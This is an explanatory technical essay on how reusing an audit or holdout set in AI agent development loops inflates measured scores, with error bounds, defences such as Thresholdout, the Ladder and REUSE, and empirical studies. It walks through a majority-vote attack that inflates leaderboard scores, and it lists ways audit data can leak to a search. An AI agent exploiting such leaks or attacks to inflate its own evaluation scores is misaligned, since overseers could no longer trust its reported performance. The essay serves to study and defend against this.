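### How reversion multiplies the possible candidates

With reversion, each decision to continue or restore doubles the number of possible searches, as in the 200-edit example. The first checkpoint can take only one form, the second can take two and the twentieth can take 2¹⁹. The total number of possible candidates is

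1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575.

The agent builds only 20 of the possible candidates, but the audit data influence which 20. An error bound must therefore cover every candidate the agent could have built.

Dwork and colleagues prove this in their paper on holdout reuse with a description-length argument. If a search has received *k* bits of information from the audit data, there are at most 2*ᵏ* possible messages, so it can build at most 2*ᵏ* different candidates next. Let β be the chance, for any one candidate, of drawing an audit set on which its reading is wrong by more than ε. Even a search that steers towards such an error can reach one only if the actual audit set gives a reading that wrong for at least one of the 2*ᵏ* candidates, and the chance of that is at most 2*ᵏ* · β.

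Hoeffding's inequality gives β = 2 · exp(−2*n*ε²). The search has received no bits before the first candidate, one before the second and 19 before the twentieth. Adding up the chances over all *K* candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2(2*ᴷ* − 1)/δ)/(2*n*)).

For 20 readings of 1,000 questions, this error bound is 9.4 points, compared with 5.8 for selecting a checkpoint only at the end. Reducing it to 5.8 points would take about 2,600 questions. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) also derives the required validation set size from the number of states a loop can reach. That number stays finite because only accepted changes alter the agent's stored skills.

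The number of possible candidates depends on how many outcomes each reading can have. A rule with three outcomes, such as continuing after a new record, waiting after a small fall and restoring an earlier checkpoint after a large one, allows about 1.7 billion candidates. If the search uses every full score, each reading can have 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 correct answers, and the number of candidates rises to about 10⁵⁷. The table shows the resulting limits.

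| What the search learns from 20 readings | Possible candidates | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (end selection) | 20 | 5.8 points |
| Two possible decisions per reading | 1,048,575 | 9.4 points |
| Three possible decisions per reading | 1.7 billion | 11.2 points |
| Every full score | about 10⁵⁷ | 26 points |

Developers could avoid reuse by dividing the audit set into 20 parts and using a new part for each reading. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes fresh data for every adaptive step as the textbook advice and notes how much data it uses. Splitting the audit set this way would leave 50 questions per reading and a limit of 26 points. Rereading all 1,000 questions is much better if the search receives only yes-or-no decisions, but by this calculation it has no advantage over splitting if the search receives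 every full score.

### Fewer improvements, fewer possible histories

There are fewer possible candidates if one of the two answers is rare. Suppose the only decision is whether a checkpoint sets a new record, and the developers commit in advance to ending the run at the fourth improvement. Then no candidate can follow more than three improvements, which leaves 6,195 possible candidates instead of more than a million. The limit falls from 9.4 points to 7.9.

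*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this kind of count to AI research agents that learn only whether each model improved on the best so far. It allows up to 50 readings and 7 improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the timing of the other six can vary in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. Counting every sequence of 50 yes-or-no answers would give a limit of 6.2 points.

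### The argument fails if other information leaks

The calculation assumes that the search learns about the audit set only through the counted decisions. Sun and colleagues state this as two conditions. The audit set must be independent of the starting system, the development data and the agent's random choices, and the search may then receive only the decisions from it. The agent can otherwise behave in any way, and it can remember every earlier decision.

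These conditions are easy to break by accident. A developer might see a reading of 71% and rewrite the agent's instructions because of it. A log file might include the full scores, or an error message might include the text of an audit question. In each case, the search receives more than one bit of information, so the count of possible candidates is too low and the 9.4-point limit no longer applies.

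Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and let the agents obtain feedback only through an evaluation program. They acknowledge that the data could still leak in two ways. A language model may have memorised parts of a public dataset before the search begins, and an agent may download a model that somebody else trained on the same examples. They banned pretrained models on tasks where this was a risk, such as the image benchmark ImageNet, but consider data collected after the language model's training a more direct solution to memorisation.

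### How lucky guesses can add up

The limit for reversion grows roughly with √(*K*/*n*), which is much faster than the limit for end selection. This could have been a weakness of the proof, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack on leaderboards that produces errors with the same rate of growth. Suppose the 1,000 questions have yes-or-no answers, and the attacker knows nothing about the subject. The attack has four steps:

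1. Write *K* complete sets of random answers.
2. Submit each set and see whether it scores at least 50%.
3. Discard the sets that score less.
4. Answer each question with the majority vote of the remaining sets.

Every set of answers has a true accuracy of 50%, and so does the final vote. On the audit set, however, the scores of the random sets vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), or 1.6 points. The sets that survive step 3 are above 50% by an average of about

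1/√(2π*n*),

which is 1.26 points. On any given audit question, each surviving set is therefore right with a probability of about 51.3%.

A slight advantage like this becomes large when many sets vote. About *K*/2 sets survive. The average lead of the right answer, in votes, grows in proportion to *K*, while the random variation in the lead grows only in proportion to √*K*. The right answer therefore wins more often as *K* increases. While the effect is small, the vote's accuracy on the audit set exceeds 50% by about

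(1/π) · √(*K*/(2*n*)) ≈ 0.23 · √(*K*/*n*).

The table compares this vote with the best single set of random answers. For the larger values of *K*, it uses a normal approximation instead of the short formula.

| Random sets submitted | Audit score of the best single set | Audit score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| 200 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
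| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 89% | 50% |

The attack does no more damage than choosing the luckiest set when it uses 20 readings, but with thousands it almost reconstructs the answers to the audit questions.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. A standard leaderboard strongly inflated the final vote's score, which was no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

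The attack uses only whether each score is at least 50%, so hiding the exact scores would not stop it. Reporting only whether a candidate beat the record gives a search less useful information, because new records soon become rare. Among 20 equally good and unrelated checkpoints, only 3.6 would set a record on average. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for running a leaderboard, relies on this.

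Dwork and colleagues give an even simpler example in their paper on statistical validity. An analyst has *n* records with *d* measurements each, all of them pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst finds out whether the average of each measurement is positive or negative. The next step is to build a combined index that adds the measurements with positive averages, subtracts the others and divides by √*d*. The true mean of any such index is zero. Its expected mean on these data is

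√(2/π) · √(*d*/*n*),

because each measurement contributes the size of its chance deviation, and all the deviations now point the same way. With 1,000 records, the index has an apparent mean of 0.11 standard deviations for 20 measurements and 0.80 for 1,000. The first *d* readings don't depend on one another at all. Only the last one responds to earlier results, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause the whole error.

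Developers can do something similar without meaning to cheat. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that the attack resembles selective ensembling, in which a team combines the predictions of models that did well on the holdout. If a team averages every checkpoint with an above-average audit score and then tests the combination on the same questions, the luck of those checkpoints adds up. Their real skill may add up too, and the audit score can't separate the two. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) confirms that for random answers, the vote's error on the holdout is below one half by an amount of order √(*K*/*n*).

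### Growth with log *K* and growth with *K*

For a given error, the number of audit questions needed grows with log *K* in end selection. When each reading can change all later candidates, the worst-case number grows with *K* itself. The difference is modest at 20 readings but very large at 1,000:

| Readings of 1,000 questions | Limit for end selection | Limit for reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8 points | 9.4 points |
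| 100 | 6.4 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 59 points |

A limit of 59 points is useless, since a reading of 80% would be consistent with a true accuracy of 21%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the adaptive guarantee as exponentially worse in the number of readings. In this example, end selection could compare about a million checkpoints before its limit reached 9.4 points, which is the limit for reversion with 20 checkpoints.

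These are worst cases, and an ordinary development loop is unlikely to approach them. The description-length argument allows for an agent that uses every decision to find the candidate with the most misleading reading. The majority vote needs many candidates with unrelated errors, and it combines them only to exploit scores that are high by chance. An agent trying to improve a program usually builds on what it already has.

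*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that this similarity is one reason worst-case errors don't occur in practice, and proves tighter limits on the error for similar models, with and without adaptive reuse. For example, if all the checkpoints in a run give the same answers to 950 of the 1,000 questions, selecting or combining them can change only the other 50 answers. Even a search that learned all 50 could raise its audit reading by at most 5 points.

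## Ways to limit what each reading reveals

Developers can make an audit set last longer by putting a program between the data and the search to withhold part of each reading. In the worst-case calculation for 20 readings of 1,000 questions, the limit on the error was 26 points when the search received every full score and 9.4 points when it received only decisions. This protection makes some answers less accurate, hides some real improvements or requires more data.

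### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, releases information about the holdout only when a candidate appears to have overfitted. It uses a training set, which the search may study freely, and a holdout set, which only the program can read. In the editing loop, these could be the search data and the audit set. The developers choose a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each candidate, the program takes these steps:

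1. Compute the candidate's score on both sets and the gap between the two scores.
2. Add random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score with a little noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

(The paper's introduction says that step 4 returns a noisy training score, but the pseudocode and the proof use the holdout score.)

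Here is an invented run with a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 2:

| Candidate | Search score | Audit score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 68 | 2 | 3.8 | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | 75 | 70 | 5 | 5.2 | 75 | 2 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 | 8 | 3.9 | 71.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 83 | 69 | 14 | 3.6 | 68.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | – | – | – | none | 0 |

The scores of 70 and 75 were already available to the search, so the first two answers reveal only that the gaps were small. The second answer is 5 points above the audit score because the program does not correct gaps of about the size of the threshold.

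The noise gives the answers a property called differential privacy: replacing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer. The search then can't learn enough about individual examples to tailor a candidate to them. Suppose the search submits *m* candidates and the budget is *B*. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value, until *B* candidates have overfitted the training set by more than τ/2. One sufficient size for the holdout is

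1536 · *B* · ln(4*m*/β)/τ².

For 20 candidates, a budget of 4, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 4.5 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Going from 20 candidates to 20,000 only about doubles the number of examples needed, provided that few of the candidates overfit.

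### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with nothing to learn. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label of −1 or 1, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. The analyst then combined the *k* of these with the strongest training correlations into one classifier.

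With 500 attributes, this classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the classifier did not overfit the holdout. Dwork and colleagues don't give a single figure for the accuracy Thresholdout returned, but they describe it as a valid estimate that could be off by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold.

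In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. A classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time, which is lower than the apparent accuracy of the false result in the first experiment. Both experiments used less noise than the proof does, and a different kind, so they are evidence that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover them.

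Thresholdout compares two estimates of the same quantity, so it doesn't transfer directly to an audit that measures something other than the search score. If a reward model scores every answer 14 points higher than human raters do, the gap between the two scores will use up the budget within a few readings, even if nothing has overfitted. If both sets use the same faulty judge, the gap will stay small while quality falls.

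The guarantee allows the first estimate to come from any source, not just a training score, so developers could use the last released audit score as the estimate for the next checkpoint. The program would then correct the estimate only when the audit score had moved by more than the threshold. However, ordinary progress would also trigger corrections and use up the budget.

### Why no method can answer every question

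Thresholdout stops answering after a set number of corrections. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient program can stay accurate indefinitely when it uses *n* examples to estimate how common various properties are in a population. Simple averages remain accurate for a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but no efficient program can stay accurate for more than about *n*³ questions if each one can depend on earlier answers.

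*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this figure to about *n*², which nearly matches what the best known efficient method achieves. Both results assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption too.

The proofs describe an analyst who uses the program's accurate answers to work out which examples the program holds. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round of roughly *n*² questions identifies one example. The questions come from a type of code invented to trace pirated films and software to the original buyer. Once the analyst knows nearly all the examples, they can easily ask a question on which those examples are misleading.

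This analyst knows the true population, which developers do not, and the attack works only if the data have enough attributes. With 1,000 examples, *n*² is a million questions, far more than an ordinary development loop involves. The results matter more for the design of audits, because a method that must handle very many readings can't guarantee an accurate answer to each one.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid this barrier by requiring an accurate score only for the best candidate so far. If *R*ₜ is the score on display after candidate *t*, their measure of error is the largest value during the run of

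|highest true accuracy among the first *t* candidates − *R*ₜ|.

This is enough for a loop that returns a single checkpoint, since it doesn't matter whether a losing checkpoint scored 64 or 61. *Climbing a shaky ladder* points out that early stopping is a case of the same problem.

The Ladder has one setting, the step size η. If a candidate's score beats the last released score by more than η, the program releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the last released score. With a step of 3 points, the 12 readings used earlier to illustrate patience give:

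| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reading | 60 | 65 | 63 | 66 | 65 | 67 | 71 | 68 | 72 | 67 | 65 | 66 |
| Released score | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| True quality | 60 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 64 |

Checkpoint 7 sets the last record, so the loop returns it rather than checkpoint 9, which got a lucky 72. But the step also hides real progress. After checkpoint 2, only a reading above 69 sets a new record, so a run that ended at checkpoint 6 would have returned checkpoint 2, which is 6 points worse. The search can count the readings since the last record, as a patience rule does, but it can't measure how far quality has dropped because the released score never falls.

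Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η releases. Describing when they happened and what they said takes about (1/η) · log(*k*/η) bits for *k* candidates, instead of at least one bit per candidate. By the counting argument used for reversion, the sampling error is then of order √(log(*k*/η)/(η*n*)). The step itself adds an error of up to η. The total is smallest when the two errors are about equal, which gives a rate of

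(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The number of readings has little effect on this rate, but halving the error takes about 8 times as many questions, compared with 4 times for end selection. *Climbing a shaky ladder* lowers the factor of 8 to between 5 and 6 by adding noise to the comparisons and the released scores. It also proves that no method can improve on the cube-root rate if its released scores stay close to the measured ones.

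The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a short run. With 20 readings of a 1,000-question set, Blum and Hardt's explicit formula gives a limit of about 30 points even at the best step size, compared with 9.4 points for plain continue-or-restore decisions. The Ladder's limit is the lower of the two only after more than 300 readings, and by then both are too high to be useful with 1,000 questions.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version with no settings. It releases a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two candidates on the same questions. If the candidates differ on 5% of 1,000 questions, one standard error is only 0.7 points. This version has no formal guarantee, but it held up well against the majority-vote attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had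 little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the method does little harm when it isn't needed.

### Several criteria or several agents

The Ladder reveals little because the best value of a single score can improve by a large margin only a few times. With several criteria, one checkpoint may be best for accuracy, another for safety and a third for a mixture. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies programs that must report the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the worst-case amount of data needed grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of candidates. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and with only about log *k* criteria it grows like √*k*.

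Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. The attacker submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined rules by majority vote. On average, it falsely reached first place in 49% of trials when it saw only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks.

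The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A developer can avoid it by committing to one weighting of the criteria before the run and releasing only the combined score.

Sharing an audit set among agents also takes more data if each agent has its own Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a competition with *M* accounts needs about *M*/ε³ examples for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten agents would need about ten times as much data as one. Keeping a single record for the whole team avoids this, but then an agent gets no credit for improving until it beats the team's best score.

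### Yes-or-no answers

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, release no scores at all. The search proposes a claim, such as "this checkpoint is better than the current one", and learns only whether it passed a test on the holdout. Suppose the search tests at most *s* claims and stops after *k* have passed. If each test has a chance of at most *p* of passing a false claim, the chance that any false claim passes is at most

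*sᵏ* · *p*,

because the answers can lead to at most about *sᵏ* different claims. To keep the overall chance at 5% with 100 claims and three passes, each test must have an error rate of at most 5 in 100 million. For many tests, the data required grows only with log(1/*p*), so the holdout needs to grow in proportion to *k* · log *s*. The same bound holds if the search stops after *k* failures, which suits an audit that rarely finds a problem.

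Unlike Thresholdout, this method can reject any number of overfitted candidates without using up its budget. A rejection doesn't show how close the candidate came to passing, but in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, AI agents searched about as well with one-bit answers as with full scores.

Strict tests also miss small improvements. REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues built on their count of possible histories, tells the search only which candidate it accepted, if any. It divides a total error rate α among all the comparisons that could arise. With one candidate per round, the comparison in round *t* after *a* acceptances gets

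δ = α/(*t*(*t* + 1) · (*a* + 1)(*a* + 2) · *N*),

where *N* is the number of ways those acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. The smallest improvement that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2*q* · ln(2/δ)/*n*),

where *q* is the share of questions that only one version gets right. With 1,000 questions, *q* at 10% and α at 5%, this is 3.2 points in round 1 and 6.3 points in round 20 after three acceptances. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would accept a measured gain of about 1.6 points.

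Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with looser rules in a loop where a language model revised a program for classifying forest cover. Each of the 30 runs lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. A separate set of 50,000 examples showed which accepted changes were false improvements.

| Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain, 2,000 audit examples | Final gain, 10,000 audit examples |
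|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
| Divide 5% evenly among 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

The first three columns of results are for 2,000 audit examples. At that size, dividing the error rate evenly among all possible tests lost two-thirds of the gain. With 10,000 examples, it lost very little. The loosest rule ended as high as REUSE, so its false acceptances did little lasting damage here.

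It is less clear why REUSE did so much better than even division. If it tested eight candidates per round, its error allowance after the first acceptance was always smaller than under even division, so looser tests can't explain the difference. But REUSE also permits choosing a single candidate on development data before each audit. That would allow looser tests and might explain some of the difference.

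### Limited readings and fresh questions

The simplest protection is to fix the number of readings before the run. If the search receives one continue-or-restore decision per reading, the earlier formula gives these budgets at 95% confidence:

| Largest acceptable error | Readings with 1,000 questions | Readings with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 30 |
| 8 points | 13 | 87 |
| 10 points | 23 | 138 |

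Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and rounds their scores, though only to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt show that rounding finer than about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test questions, does not stop the majority-vote attack. For 1,000 questions, that threshold is about 3.2 percentage points.

Giving feedback less often also helps. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints in four stages of five, receives audit feedback only at the end of each stage, and continues from the best of the five. The search could have built 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 different candidates, so the limit for 1,000 questions is 7.2 points instead of 9.4. Blum and Hardt cite an earlier method whose error grows similarly, with √(*r* · log(*k*)/*n*) for *r* rounds of feedback.

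Developers could instead use 250 fresh questions for each stage. That removes adaptive reuse entirely, but the smaller samples raise the limit to 11.6 points. Fresh questions are still useful if information may have leaked, because a log file that exposed the text of the first-stage questions would give the search no information about the second-stage ones.

Hiding details can't make an audit informative when it has very few examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving agents that receives only the overall pass rate on a frozen holdout, not the failed cases. In its largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which the paper treats as evidence of a general improvement. But 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases out of 19, which could easily be chance. The other holdouts had four to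 eight cases, so one case changed the pass rate by 12.5 to 25 points. For suites of fewer than 20 cases, the system uses no holdout.

A final test set also leaves fewer questions for the audit. If developers keep 300 of 1,000 questions for a single final reading, the limit for 20 continue-or-restore decisions rises from 9.4 points with all 1,000 questions to 11.2 points with the remaining 700. In return, they get an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy, with a standard error of 2.3 points if that accuracy is 80%. Nakkiran and Błasiok also recommend a second holdout for measuring the strength of claims that have passed.

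## What reuse of test data has done in practice

With 1,000 questions and 1,000 continue-or-restore decisions, the worst-case limit on the error was 59 points. Researchers have reused some public test sets far more than 1,000 times, usually with exact scores and no protection. Studies that measured the resulting error mostly found that it was about a point or less on large test sets. They found much larger errors on some small test sets, and when AI agents could train on the test examples.

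### Rebuilt image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 (tiny images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), two benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. Researchers commonly tuned their models on the same images they used to report results. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, repeated the original labelling procedures, and scored a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

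Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to roughly five years of progress.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
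| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images, each measured accuracy is within about a point of its true value. The remaining explanations are that the models had adapted to the old images or that the new images were harder.

The models ranked almost the same on the new test sets as on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. If adaptation had caused the drop in accuracy, the later models should have lost the most, since they followed more years of tuning on the same images. They would have kept gaining on the old test set while stalling on the new one.

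Recht and colleagues' conclusion that better models are also more robust depends on the scale used to measure the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error less than doubled. Recht and colleagues found that a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on a normal curve, fits the results better than plain percentages. On that scale, both models fall by 0.45. This is still evidence against adaptation, because the later model didn't lose more than the earlier one.

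Differences in difficulty are a plausible cause of the drops. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had at least ten paid workers judge whether each candidate image belonged to its class. They then used these votes to build three test sets, all with correctly labelled images from the same source. Compared with the original test images, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set of images with the most votes, 3.2 points lower on the set selected for at least 70% agreement, and 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original distribution of votes.

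The experiment can't rule out that reusing the test data inflated every model's measured accuracy by roughly the same number of points. That error wouldn't affect the developer's choice between checkpoints, but it would make the reported accuracy of the chosen checkpoint too high.

### 120 competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching old and new data because Kaggle randomly divides most test sets into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission, so that part is heavily reused. The private part stays fresh until Kaggle uses it to compute the final ranking.

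Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and it was as likely to be negative as positive. The other five had larger gaps:

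| Competition | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Split was not random |
| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only 7 people, split by person |
| Text or non-text images | 90 | 210 | Very small test set |
| 2019 machine-learning month | 209 | 209 | Very small test set |
| Sentiment of reviews | 400 | 100 | Very small test set |

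A test set can have far fewer independent observations than examples. The more than 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people, so they are closer to seven independent observations than to 4,000 for testing whether a model works on a new person. An audit set of 1,000 questions written from 10 templates has the same weakness.

Small test sets didn't always produce large gaps. In three other competitions with 50 to 300 public examples, the average gap stayed within about 2 points, even though each received more than 1,200 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

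An average over all submissions is a poor guide to the best ones, which matter most to a developer who will keep only one checkpoint. Roelofs and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores. In the four competitions with the most entries, the largest deviations were about 1 point. Public scores were too high in a competition on predicting insurance purchases and too low in one on speech recognition.

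They also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. Unusually large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary selection bias. With nearly 200,000 test examples, as in the insurance competition, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

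The most heavily used competition had 35,247 submissions and showed no visible overfitting. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because Roelofs and colleagues give the size of the public test set as 249,344 examples in their main text and 696 in their appendix. The very narrow error bars in their graph fit the larger figure.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable, and suspect that shifts between test data and real use are a bigger problem. But unlike an agent whose instructions mention only the score, Kaggle contestants have a reason not to chase the public score, because they know that the private data will decide who wins.

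### Leaderboards that did mislead

Some contestants tune their entries to the public score anyway. In a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that this team had said it "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The public score peaked sharply at the settings the team chose, but the private score did not. The top ten teams had similar scores, so even a small error could account for the fall of seven places.

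*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more competitions with large gaps between public and private scores and attributes the gaps to overfitting. But it includes some of these competitions because their gaps were the largest, and harder private examples can also cause a gap.

The ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, used a much smaller test. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a real risk of overfitting. Selection bias alone could greatly inflate the best score. If 10,000 unrelated systems each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score about 69% by chance. Real entries resemble one another and differ in quality, so the actual bias was probably far smaller.

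### Why the worst case is rare

One explanation is that researchers test similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. The figure would be 62% for models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

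This similarity increases the number of models that researchers can safely test, but it helps less with reversion. By a standard calculation, researchers can test 257,397 models, fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 images before one of the scores is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the similarity raises that number about fourfold. Each decision to continue or restore an earlier checkpoint doubles the number of possible candidates, so a fourfold increase allows only two more decisions. Under a stronger assumption, that models differ only on hard images and make independent errors there, the number rises to about 100 million, which allows eight or nine more decisions than the standard calculation.

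Tests with many possible answers are also harder to overfit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with *m* equally likely classes and *n* examples, *k* readings can raise a guesser's score above chance by at most about

√(*k* · log *n*/(*n* · *m*)),

as long as *k* is small compared with *n*/*m*. The same inflation therefore takes about *m* times as many readings as *m* grows. A wrong guess among 1,000 classes rules out only one of them, whereas a wrong yes-or-no guess reveals the answer.

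Feldman and colleagues also deliberately tried to inflate a model's score on the ImageNet test set. They started from a model that was right about 75% of the time and varied its answers between its two most likely classes for each image. After 5,000 readings of the score, their best attack had raised it by about 3 points without improving the model. The majority-vote attack on 50,000 yes-or-no questions would have gained about 7 points. Having many possible answers probably gives an open-ended audit some protection too, but a multiple-choice audit with four options gets little. Feldman and colleagues consider such attacks too elaborate for a researcher to carry out by accident.

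The third explanation concerns how analysts use what they learn. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study analysts who gradually forget. If two analysts start from different beliefs and then see the same reading, the difference between their beliefs shrinks by a factor of at least λ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case error then depends not on the number of readings but on

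log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ).

This quantity is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. The more an analyst remembers, the closer the limit gets to the usual limit for adaptive reuse. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for analysts who give their first impressions the most weight.

Forgetting probably doesn't protect AI agents from overfitting, because they often keep a written log of every experiment and can consult all of it before each edit. However, the agents that Bertran, Roth and Wu tested kept such logs and still didn't overfit under normal conditions.

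### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues suggest that good machine-learning strategies are short. An agent may read hundreds of scores, but the strategy it learns from them might be as short as "use this architecture with that optimiser", which leaves little room for details that suit only the validation data.

To test this, they used three kinds of agent, all instances of Claude Opus. An explorer edited a training script for up to several hundred iterations and received a score on the validation set after each one. A compressor read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer started afresh with only this description, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

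The researchers used the validation set for the search and kept a separate holdout that no agent could read. They ran the experiment on eight datasets. Each time the explorer set a new record, they passed its strategy to a reproducer, which counted as matching the explorer if its validation result was no more than 5% worse in relative terms.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Records matched with 32 tokens |
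|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Generate images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
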